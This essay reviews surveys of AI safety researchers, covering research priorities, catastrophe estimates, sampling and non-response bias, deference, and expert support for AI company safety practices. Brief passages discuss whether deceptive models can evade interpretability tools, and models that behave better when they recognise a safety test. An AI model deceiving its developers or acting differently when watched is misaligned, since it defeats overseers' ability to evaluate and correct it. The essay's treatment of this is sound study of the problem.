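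A likely explanation is that research preferences are easy to observe. People see which papers their colleagues write and which projects get funding. They learn about colleagues' timelines mostly from those who choose to write about them, and someone who expects AGI in three years has more reason to write than someone who expects it in twenty. Misjudging colleagues' views can affect people's work. A researcher might drop a useful project because they wrongly expect colleagues to object that it could also improve capabilities.

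More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. This may seem inconsistent with their relaxed view of research that advances capabilities. AE Studio guessed that respondents thought capabilities were already advancing so fast that alignment research would add little to the pace. That would reconcile the two answers, but respondents did not give it as their reason.

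Respondents generally did not think alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI, or that existing projects covered the plausible approaches well. But they were more optimistic about making significant progress before AGI than they expected one another to be. These answers are compatible because significant progress can fall well short of a solution. AE Studio took the pessimistic answers as support for funding neglected approaches, a conclusion it had an interest in. It acknowledged that most such approaches would belong to the theoretical category that respondents liked least. The same answers could also support putting more people on the most popular directions, or slowing AI down to buy time.

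AE Studio recruited almost everyone through posts on two online forums, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. One critic gave up on the questionnaire because it was long and poorly worded in places, and suspected that those who finished it were mostly junior people with more time. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, about 75% had done that work for more than a year, and respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and many other organisations.

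The critic was probably right that the sample was junior. Most respondents were under 30, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years. Of the 93 donations respondents directed to AI safety organisations, 63 went to AI Safety Camp and MATS, which train newcomers. A list of employers that each had at least one respondent doesn't show how many senior people took part. But seniority may not matter much for the ranking of research directions. A representative of MATS reported that its applicants and its mentors, who are more experienced, ranked the broad directions in a similar order. There is no similar comparison for the timelines result.

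The company also found that women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of control rather than coexistence with AI, and more likely to want other disciplines involved. But men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and the dozen or so women were too few to support much of a conclusion.

### Agreement on testing, division over mechanisms

"Interpretability" and "theory" are broad headings, so an average for either can hide disputes about particular kinds of work. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Their study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran from December 2024 to March 2025. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 rated at least one area, and each area received about five assessments on average.

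Respondents rated the importance and tractability of research areas from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

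The top area, with a score of 21.25, was forecasting which new abilities will emerge as developers build larger models. Tests of whether models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second, followed by tests for deception and scheming, and then the monitoring of AI agents. Respondents ranked practical testing far above the mathematical theory of deep learning, which took several of the lowest places.

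The exact order means very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had chosen the neutral 3, its score would have fallen to about 18.4, and it would have ranked sixth instead of first. The bottom three areas also had three raters each. Nine people rated AI agent monitoring, which ranked high, and sixteen rated detecting hidden capabilities, which ranked sixth.

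The variance of the ratings (the square of the standard deviation) is more useful for finding disputes. Answers spread evenly over the five options would give a variance of about 2, and a higher variance means that answers were concentrated towards the two ends of the scale.

| Research area | Rank (of 76) | Mean importance | Variance, importance | Variance, tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
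| Detecting hidden capabilities | 6 | 4.38 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 16 |
| Security of systems with many AI agents | 8 | 4.57 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 6–7 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 7–8 |
| Datacentre security | 34 | 4.14 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 7 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 2.63 | 2.97 | 12 |
| Foundations of interpretability | 55 | 3.38 | 2.55 | 1.29 | 7–8 |
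| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 2.95 | 2.17 | 6–7 |

Experts agreed that it was worth finding out whether interpretability methods work. They were deeply divided over feature and circuit analysis, the attempt to identify which parts of a network represent particular concepts or carry out particular computations. With so few raters, one or two strong opinions can produce a large variance, but the result suggests that people who favor "interpretability" in a survey such as AE Studio's may disagree about what interpretability researchers should be doing.

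*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, found that even researchers with the same safety goals were still following different approaches and had not settled what a successful result would look like. It also criticised the habit of accepting plausible explanations of how a model works without testing them rigorously. The experts' preference for validation therefore looks sensible, because researchers who cannot tell a correct explanation from a plausible one will find it hard to agree on which method deserves more money.

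Averages also hide disagreement about verifiable architectures, which are AI designs that could be proved safe. AE Studio's respondents placed this sort of work in their least popular category. In the 2025 survey, its average importance was a respectable 3.92, but the variances for both importance and tractability were well above 2. Evidently, some experts thought it was among the most valuable work in the field and others thought it was nearly worthless.

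The choice of raters also affects the results. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written the papers used as examples of each area, and encouraged them to rate only subjects they knew. Many respondents were therefore judging their own speciality, so it is unsurprising that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. Low scores are more striking than high ones, because specialists have little reason to undervalue their own subject. The ranking leaves out 29 areas that too few people rated, including every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, so the survey can't show what safety researchers think of that work.

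The definition of tractability favoured cheap, quick projects. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and several other kinds of security engineering had similar gaps. Such work may need far more than $10 million and two years. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise with a similar result. More than 20 leaders and experts ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems first for importance, but a shared library of security tools and guidance first for cost-effectiveness. People who agree entirely about the dangers may therefore still fund different things, depending on how much money they have and how long they can wait.

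### Will interpretability tools catch deceptive AI?

In its 2026 polls, CaML asked whether interpretability tools can reveal a model that is trying to deceive its developers. Among forum voters, 84% expected such models to evade the tools, while the panel's average response was close to neutral, at +0.4.

The panellists' answers varied around the average, with a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought that deceptive models would defeat the tools only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave the models a great deal of influence over training, for instance by letting them train their successors. This panellist did not expect models to succeed if developers took reasonable precautions. Another predicted a "cat-and-mouse, evolutionary-arms-race-style dynamic", in which neither side would win for good. The two disagree partly about how careful AI companies will be, which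 interpretability research cannot settle.

The gap between the two groups may be smaller than it looks. With 14 people and that much spread, the average of a larger group of similar researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to +2. The 84% includes everyone who voted above neutral, and the instructions asked people to treat their vote as a level of credence, so a vote just above the midpoint meant "a little more likely than not". CaML also used the panel's feedback to add clarifications before the forum vote, so the change in wording could explain some of the difference.

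The forum vote also does not necessarily conflict with the popularity of interpretability in 2024, because someone can expect today's tools to fail against a deceptive model and want more research for that reason. Others may doubt that interpretability is the best approach, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* considers whether researchers could detect deception just as well without it.

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in normal use. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) asked whether this would make safety benchmarks useless. One voter argued that developers could build tests from records of real use, so that even somewhat superhuman systems would be unsure whether they were being tested. Another replied that the results would still be misleading if a model behaved differently when it thought there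 was a 30% chance of a test than when it thought there was none.

### Who voted, and on what

The 1,444 forum votes came from fewer than 1,444 people, because one person could vote on every statement. Each statement drew 96 votes on average. Voters agreed most widely that alignment should promote compassion alongside traits such as honesty, with 89% in favour and an average vote of +2.4. That result may reflect the views of the effective altruism movement, which the forum serves, as much as those of alignment researchers. Voters were also fairly united in their pessimism about research on s-risks. Only 3 of 73 thought it was on track, and the panel leaned the same way.

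Howie Lempel, who had interviewed Garfinkel about AI risk in 2020, objected that the panel did not represent core alignment researchers. By his count, about five of its 14 members worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, another focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more was unusually concerned with suffering. He doubted anyone would say that close to half of core alignment researchers worked on such subjects. He also thought the organisers had understated the problem by placing it among the caveats at the end. CaML accepted that the panel leaned towards s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering), but said it helped to include people who had thought deeply about the subject.

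Lempel's objection is decisive on whether s-risk work deserves more money than work on existential risk, because the panel's lean towards "yes" is what one would expect from its membership. The objection matters less for deceptive AI, since concern for animals doesn't obviously affect a person's view of interpretability tools. The problem there is that few panellists specialise in those tools.

Forum voters were most divided on whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Part of this split came from different standards of comparison, so two voters could agree on who works on what and still give opposite answers. People who agreed tended to compare the attention given to animals and digital minds with the amount of suffering at stake, while people who disagreed tended to compare it with the general public's attention, which is even lower.

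An earlier round of polls had a different problem. In June, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, asked whether robust alignment requires developers to intervene during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. They told respondents to disagree if they thought later training was enough or if they thought alignment needed an entirely new approach. Someone optimistic about current methods and someone who thought them hopeless could therefore give the same answer.

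Another statement in that round was that researchers underrate aligning AI to specific values, compared with controlling it. One voter called control a waste of time. Another preferred control to an incomplete alignment solution that might backfire, because control was a less reliable but safer stopgap that could provide a few more years. These two disagreed about strategy, while a third was unsure what "specific values" covered. The organisers explained that the term meant any goal other than deference to humans.

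Vasco Grilo, a forum member, declined to vote in the July round because his answers could have ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions. He wanted questions precise enough for a forecasting site, and accepted that fewer people would then take part. The organisers agreed that there might be a trade-off between clarity and accessibility. Another participant changed their answer to one statement considerably after learning from a comment what the organisers had meant.

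## Why do surveys of similar researchers give different answers?

The 2020 survey on threat models also asked how likely an AI catastrophe was. Its 75 respondents gave a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. Nine months later, in May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked a similar question of about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, many of them at the same organisations. The 44 who replied gave a mean of about 40% and a median of 30%.

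Bensinger asked two questions about the chance that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first, the cause was that humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and the answers had a mean of 30% and a median of 20%. The 40% comes from the second, in which the cause was that AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. This second question is closer to the 2020 question.

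The gap is wider than it looks, because the 2020 question was broader and should have produced higher answers. It covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including misuse and war. The 2020 respondents attributed only about half of the probability of catastrophe to misaligned AI, so it is fairer to compare Bensinger's 40% with roughly 12% than with 23%. The 12% is approximate because the most worried respondents may have divided the probability differently from the rest, and some of the "other" scenarios may also have involved misaligned AI.

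The two surveys' means were 17 points apart, and chance is an unlikely cause. If the answers in both surveys had the same standard deviation as those at the 2026 Summit (24 points), two random samples of these sizes from one large population would typically have means about five points apart.

### Who answered

MIRI's staff are among the most pessimistic people in the field. Of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, five worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in 2020. Those five gave an average answer of 80%. Excluding them lowers the survey's mean from about 40% to 35%, which closes less than a third of the gap.

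More MIRI staff may have replied without saying where they worked. The 17 people who left the employer blank averaged about 45%, while the 22 who named an employer other than MIRI averaged 28%. If the blank group was a mixture of MIRI staff at 80% and other people at 28%, it included five or six people from MIRI. Removing them as well would bring the mean down to 28%, only five points above the 2020 result. But people with high estimates may have been less willing to name any employer. The medians stay far apart in either case, since the 22 people who named another employer had a median of 26%.

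The other differences in who was surveyed explain little of the gap. Both surveys went to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the funder Open Philanthropy. Bensinger's survey also went to OpenAI, people who had recently left it, and DeepMind. The 2020 survey instead added eight other organisations, several of which had priorities besides advanced AI. Respondents who named OpenAI as their employer averaged 21%, so including them lowered Bensinger's mean, and nobody named DeepMind.

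Non-response could explain much more of the difference. About 73 people did not answer Bensinger's survey. If they had answered and averaged 10%, the mean for everyone he approached would have been about 21%, slightly below the 2020 figure. The data are consistent with any mean from 15%, if all 73 had put the chance of catastrophe at zero, to 77%, if all had put it at 100%. The 2020 survey has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If its 60 non-respondents had answered and averaged 40%, its mean would have been 31%.

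Survey researchers rarely find out what non-respondents think. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an early survey on when machines would match human abilities, Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought the idea was confused would refuse to take part. One conference speaker did refuse, calling the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did, and the dates they gave did not suggest that non-respondents expected such machines later than everyone else. But three answers are very few, and the 25 people who ignored a personal appeal are the ones most likely to have strong objections.

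### How the organisers asked

The 2020 respondents picked their estimate from a list of 33 percentages. Fourteen were below 10%, starting at 0.0001%, and only two were above 90%. Bensinger, whose survey let people write any number, suspected that the closely spaced options at the low end of the list had made low answers seem normal. He had to scroll down three pages on his own screen before he saw 65%.

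Answer scales can influence people's answers. In *Response scales*, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues describe an experiment from the 1980s in which people reported how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". People given the lower range reported watching less and guessed that other people watched less too. They probably took the middle of the scale to be typical. The middle option in the 2020 survey was 20%, so this effect might have lowered the answer of someone who would otherwise have said 50%. It can't explain why half the respondents answered 10% or less. They may have responded to the number of low options instead, but in *Response Alternatives*, Schwarz and Hippler (1990) warn that psychologists understand these processes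 too poorly to predict which effect will appear.

Answers shifted far more when a survey asked for odds instead of percentages. In 2023 Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median was 2%. In a follow-up they first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more.

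Katja Grace, who leads large surveys of machine-learning authors, discusses this result in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She doubts that people who write 5% mean a tiny fraction of a percent, since they could have written 0% or 1%. She also notes that authors who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who haven't. Her argument is probably even stronger for safety researchers, many of whom had settled on a number before anyone surveyed them. But it doesn't rule out smaller shifts, and a shift from 30% to 10% would be enough to explain the difference between surveys.

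Bensinger's question was also open to interpretation. One respondent answered 50% but said the figure would be about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another gave 38% as an alternative to 56%, and a third gave 85% as an alternative to 96%. Using the lower figure for all three would reduce the mean by only 1.5 percentage points, but respondents who didn't comment may have had similar doubts.

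Readers also disagreed about how much of the future's value had to be lost for the loss to count as "drastic". Bensinger thought 10% was enough, while others thought it had to be most of the value. He had left the threshold vague partly because many of the AI catastrophes people discuss would destroy nearly everything of value, which would count as drastic on either reading. But the threshold matters a lot for someone who expects a future that is good but much worse than it could have been.

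One of the 2020 organisers suggested that "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", even though the two phrases were meant to be equivalent. Some 2020 respondents may also have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, despite being given a different definition. Both effects would help explain the gap.

Another ambiguity in the 2020 question should have raised estimates instead. In the discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader pointed out that the definition seemed to include a nuclear war that an aligned AGI would have prevented had it been built in time. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so, but guessed that few respondents had thought of them. Another reader objected that the question combined the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little, so nobody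 could use the answer to decide whether to fund AI research or shut it down. Anyone who counted both dangers would have given a higher estimate, which makes the low 2020 result harder to explain.

Questionnaire length is a weak explanation for the different answers. Bensinger thought his short survey might have attracted people who were busier or less interested in the subject, and less interested people would presumably give lower estimates. The longer questionnaire also had a higher response rate, 56% against 38%.

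### The surveyor's reputation

People may understate their fears in public because a high P(doom) sounds eccentric. One respondent to the 2020 survey later recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% when he expected respected colleagues to say 10%. He gave his real view anyway, but he had noticed himself quoting unusually low numbers in conversation with people he thought a high number would put off. This might explain why estimates people give under their own names tend to be lower than Bensinger's result. It does little to explain the gap between the two surveys, because the organisers of both published the answers without names.

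Respondents knew who Bensinger was. He decided to run the survey after an online argument in which he criticised an analysis for giving some AI risks a low probability. He acknowledged that respondents who had followed the argument might have anchored on it or leaned towards the answer they thought he wanted.

Experiments on ordinary web surveys suggest that knowing a survey's topic and sponsor affects what people answer more than whether they answer. In *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error*, Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues invited members of two web panels to a survey and varied the topic and sponsor they announced. This made little difference to who took part, but it affected some answers. Participation also varied little in 2022, when Grace sent invitations under the logos of MIRI, AI Impacts, Oxford and others. The first round drew response rates of 8%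 to 9% for every combination of logos she tried. But that was an informal test on thousands of strangers, most of whom had probably never heard of MIRI, so the result may not apply to Bensinger, who was writing to colleagues.

Survey answers can change quickly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked how likely unimpeded AI development was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Some of the rise must come from persuasive arguments, but some may be politeness towards a speaker who was also running the survey, and the design can't separate the two. The initial median of 50% also partly reflects who chose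 to attend.

Bensinger's colleagues may have echoed his views, but their answers did not fully match his expectations. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to his survey's first question. Of the 19 respondents who named one of those organisations, 11 (58%) gave an answer above 10%.

MIRI's larger share of the sample is the only explanation supported by data, and the medians remain far apart after accounting for it. Non-response, the phrase "drastically less" and Bensinger's reputation could each have contributed to the remaining gap. Because the two surveys differed in all these ways at once, nobody can work out how much each difference mattered.

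### Whom to count

A survey needs a sampling frame, the list of people from which its sample is drawn. For machine-learning researchers, AI Impacts can use a list of people who have published at six leading venues. Alignment researchers have no equivalent list. Much of their work appears on forums or stays inside companies, so a list of published authors would miss many of them.

Organisers therefore rely on contacts. Bensinger's figure of 117 recipients was partly a guess. At OpenAI, a colleague posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members, asked only those who fitted the description to reply, and estimated their number. At the Future of Humanity Institute, a representative sent it to a broad group and thought five to eight of them might not belong. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of researchers in AI safety and ethics, relied on people who attended one association's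 events and on the organisers' professional networks, and under-represented industry researchers. The disputes over the 2026 Summit's guest list and the makeup of CaML's panel arose from the same problem.

The choice of sampling frame can affect a survey's result more than anything respondents happen to be thinking about that day. A survey with equal numbers of people like Bensinger's MIRI and OpenAI respondents would report a mean of about 50%. If a tenth were like the MIRI respondents and the rest like the OpenAI respondents, the mean would be about 27%. Neither mixture is correct, because no one has decided what share of the field each organisation makes up, or whether a senior researcher should count for more than a new one.

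Even a survey with a perfect list of safety researchers and a 100% response rate would reach only people who had chosen the work. Suppose 1,000 people hear the case for AI risk, and 100 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 40% while the other 900 put it at 2%. If 60 of the more worried group and nine of the others take up safety research, the average estimate will be about 35% in the field and about 6% among everyone who heard the case.

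The 35% could still be right. The worried people may have understood the argument better, and people usually learn something about a problem by working on it. But a survey of the field can't show whether they are more worried because they know more or joined because they were already worried.

### When answers share a source

Many people's estimates depend on someone else's. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) complains that people treat one another's dates for advanced AI as independent judgements, when all may derive from the same ten or so people. *Deference on AI timelines* describes an October 2022 survey that tested this, in which 91 forum users named the three sources they deferred to most. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as any other source. Next came Daniel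 Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky.

The survey may understate how much people defer. Anyone could take part, and it is embarrassing to admit having no view of one's own. Some of the less popular sources may also have taken their views from the more popular ones. And respondents had to decide for themselves how closely they must examine someone else's argument before counting its conclusion as their own view.

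A formula shows how much evidence a survey loses when its respondents share sources. Call a person's error the difference between their estimate and the one that the available evidence best supports. When errors are independent, they tend to cancel out, and the variance of the average is one person's variance divided by the number of people, n. If any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The average is then only as precise as one from a smaller number of independent people:

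effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At a correlation of 0.3, the 59 answers in the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* count as about 3.2 independent answers (59 / 18.4). At a correlation of 0.1, they count as 8.7. Adding respondents hardly helps, because at 0.3 even a million answers would count as only 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution.

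The formula assumes that everyone's errors have the same variance, that every pair of errors has the same correlation, and that the average weights all answers equally. In practice, people at the same organisation probably share more of their errors with one another than with outsiders. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure r from a single round of answers, because an error everyone shares shifts all the answers equally and leaves their spread unchanged. The wide range of answers at the Summit therefore doesn't prove that the attendees reached their views independently.

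The Summit figures can at least show what 0.3 would mean. With a standard deviation of 24 points between attendees, a value of 0.3 implies that the whole group could easily be about 16 points too high or too low. The standard error of their 34% mean would then be about 16 points, instead of the 3 points that the usual formula for independent answers gives.

The correction applies when someone uses the average as evidence of how dangerous AI is. It isn't needed if the aim is to learn what the attendees think, because each of the 59 answers then counts in full.

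### A better survey

AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning authors are a useful model for limiting and checking bias in who responds. In 2023 the organisers wrote individually to about 20,000 people on a fixed list, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They also looked up details about people who had not replied, and found that women had responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate. To check whether worried people had inflated the result, they separately analysed respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. That group's median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was the same as the median for all respondents.

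Some of this would work less well among safety researchers. Most of them have already thought about the subject, and a surveyor couldn't hide the topic when inviting them. The field is also so small that most people would know a surveyor who worked in it. An outside organisation with no known position would be a better choice, and it could publish its rule for whom to include before sending any invitations. It could then report results by type of employer, so that readers could see how much the average depends on the mix of employers. The categories would have to be large enough to keep individuals from being identified.

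The organisers could test the effects of wording and answer scale by assigning both at random, as AI Impacts does with several of its questions. Half the respondents could get the 2020 question and half Bensinger's, and half of each group could choose from the 2020 list of answers while the rest wrote in a number. With 120 respondents as varied as those at the Summit, chance would typically produce a difference of about four points between the two scales. An effect as large as the gap between the 2020 and 2021 means would therefore be obvious, but a five-point effect would be hard to distinguish from chance.

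Grace suggests dealing with non-response by paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the better-paid group had a higher response rate and a lower average level of worry, people who normally don't reply would probably be less worried than those who do.

Respondents could also give two estimates, one based on their own reasoning and one that takes account of what other people believe. They could then name the people who influenced them most. A reader of Bensinger's results expected the second set of estimates to be closer together. Finally, anonymous codes could link one person's answers across surveys. The 2020 and 2021 surveys went to four of the same organisations, so some people probably answered both. Codes would have made it easy to tell whether the same researchers had given different numbers or different researchers had replied.

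## Where do experts agree on what AI companies should do?

Researchers whose estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ tenfold may still want AI companies to take the same precautions. The main evidence is a survey that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, ran in April and May 2023. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts, chosen for their publications and their roles at relevant organisations, and 51 (55%) replied. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and most of the others worked at universities, think tanks or nonprofits.

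The survey contained 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, which respondents rated from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) or marked "I don't know". The term "AGI labs" covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which say they aim to build AGI, as well as Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research. The statements came from what the companies already did or planned to do, the research literature and discussions with experts. Thirty were compulsory, and 36 to 39 people answered each of the 20 optional ones.

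On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a statement and fewer than 5% disagreed. The mean rating was +1.39. Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed with each of these five practices:

- **Risk assessment before deployment.** The company identifies and evaluates a powerful model's risks before releasing it.
- **Dangerous-capability evaluations.** The company tests whether a model could, for example, manipulate people, seek power or help someone cause harm.
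- **Third-party audits.** The company pays outsiders to audit a powerful model before release.
- **Usage restrictions.** The company limits who can use a model, what they can use it for and whether it can reach the internet.
- **Red teaming.** The company hires outside teams to attack a model and find its weaknesses before release.

Monitoring of released systems and internal review of research before publication had the same level of support. Risk assessment before deployment had the most support, with 47 people strongly in favour and nobody against.

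### The least popular practices

The statement that companies should notify their competitors before releasing a powerful model was the only one without majority support. Several others had much less support than the most widely supported ones.

| AGI labs should… | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 42% | 29% | 13% | 16% |
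| notify people whom a model will harm before deploying it | 56% | 17% | 6% | 22% |
| not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 57% | 16% | 16% | 11% |
| adopt an enterprise risk management framework | 57% | 12% | 6% | 25% |
| let researchers from other labs examine models before release | 59% | 8% | 15% | 18% |
| notify a state actor before deploying powerful models | 73% | 12% | 10% | 6% |

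Even here, outright opposition never exceeded about 16%. Three times as many people agreed as disagreed with notifying other labs, and most of the rest were neutral or unsure. Schuett and colleagues suspected that many respondents didn't know what enterprise risk management was (managing all of an organisation's risks within one system) and admitted they should have explained it. Low support in this survey therefore mostly reflects doubt or unfamiliarity.

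### Company staff and outsiders

Schuett and colleagues reported that staff of AI companies agreed with the statements more strongly than outsiders did, but this is doubtful. It would be surprising, since the companies would bear the costs. The reported averages were 1.54 for company staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, but the averages listed for individual statements, taken across all 50, come to about 1.4 for both company staff and academics. The significance test also treated every rating as a separate observation, although each person gave dozens, which can make a chance difference look meaningful.

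The differences on particular practices are more interesting, though none was statistically significant.

| Practice | AI companies | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
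| Let researchers from other labs examine models before release | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Company staff were less enthusiastic about stopping work or reporting to governments, and more enthusiastic about scrutiny by their peers. Because the groups were so small and the analysis corrected for 50 comparisons, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. The pattern plausibly hints at where negotiations over these practices would be difficult, but a larger survey could easily overturn it.

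### Later surveys

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed experts in August 2024 on whether such measures would work. Of the 303 experts approached, 76 completed the questionnaire. Their fields ranged from AI safety to election integrity and biological weapons. They rated 27 measures against four dangers: disruption of critical sectors such as digital infrastructure, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

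Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support. Between 70% and 91% of respondents, depending on the danger, agreed that this would effectively reduce the risk. Agreement ranged from 70% to 86% for risk assessment before deployment and from 62% to 87% for third-party audits. When respondents chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination, almost two-thirds included audits, well above the 37% expected if people picked ten of the 27 measures at random. Uuk and colleagues named eight priority measures that more than 40% of respondents had picked, a threshold barely above chance.

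Their respondents gave reasons for their answers, which the 2023 survey hadn't asked for. Supporters of incident reporting pointed to aviation, where reports of near misses help prevent crashes. Some experts warned that audits lack standard methods and depend on the auditor's independence, and that a company assessing its own model has an interest in releasing it.

Experts can also support a practice in principle without thinking it very effective. In 2023, 87% of respondents agreed that companies should check customers' identities before giving them access to powerful models, and nobody disagreed. In 2024, respondents rated identity checks relatively low on effectiveness, and 9% called them technically infeasible, the highest share for any measure.

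The two surveys aren't fully independent, because Uuk and colleagues took many of their measures from the 2023 paper and Noemi Dreksler worked on both. But the 2024 sample was very different. Only about 8% of respondents worked in industry, so the results show that audits and incident reports also appeal to people outside the companies.

In the 2025 Delphi study that ranked AI risks, Saeri and colleagues also asked the 272 experts who should deal with them. For nearly all of the 24 risks, the experts gave "high" or "primary" responsibility both to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A rating counted as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Many of the ratings for developers met this standard, even though the same experts differed sharply over the probability of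 catastrophe. They agreed less about groups with a middling share of responsibility. Saeri and colleagues thought this disagreement was largely about values, such as how far to blame a company that supplies computing power for what others do with it, so more data wouldn't settle it.

The experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12% when they assumed that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Saeri and colleagues deliberately described these efforts only briefly, and acknowledged that each expert may have imagined different policies. They didn't ask which measures would work, and proposed a separate Delphi study to find out.

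A Policy Delphi is a variant of the Delphi method designed to expose disagreements instead of building consensus. *Governing rapid technological change*, published in December 2025, describes one held in mid-2024 with 29 European experts. In the first round, the researchers looked for the issues that most divided the experts, including gaps in the EU's rules, the role of citizens and the need for an industrial policy on AI. Few of the participants came from industry, so this study, like the 2024 survey, had little input from the people who would have to carry out the practices.

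### Why different risk estimates can lead to the same practice

Suppose a precaution would remove a fraction r of the risk. To someone whose P(doom) is P, it is worth having if

P × r > c

where c is its cost, expressed as the smallest cut in risk that the person would accept in return for it.

Suppose an audit would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. That is a cut of 0.2 percentage points for someone who puts the risk at 2%, and 6 points for someone who puts it at 60%. Suppose also that both would accept a month's delay to a new model for each 0.1-point cut in risk. If the audit takes a month, both want it. If it takes a year, it has to cut the risk by at least 1.2 points, so only the person at 60% still wants it. Both would strongly favour the audit in a questionnaire that didn't mention delay.

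Tests also appeal to people who expect opposite results from them. Someone who thinks a model is safe expects an evaluation to confirm it, while someone who thinks it is dangerous expects the evaluation to reveal the danger. They may not disagree about what the company should do until someone has to decide whether the results are bad enough to stop the release.

People with different threat models can also want the same practice for different reasons. One person may want auditors to check whether a model helps people build weapons, while another may want them to check whether it deceives its developers. Similarly, Saeri and colleagues point out that safeguards built into a model can reduce several risks at once, because one model can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask respondents for their reasons, so nobody knows how much each of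 these explanations contributed to the agreement they found.

### Is the agreement cheap?

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two evaluators assess the 2023 paper. Both valued it, but *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warned against treating abstract agreement as a guide to what would happen in practice. The evaluator asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or audits if these significantly delayed product releases. *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* also raises a problem with the choice of statements. Some came from the companies' own practices, so company staff could be expected to approve of them.

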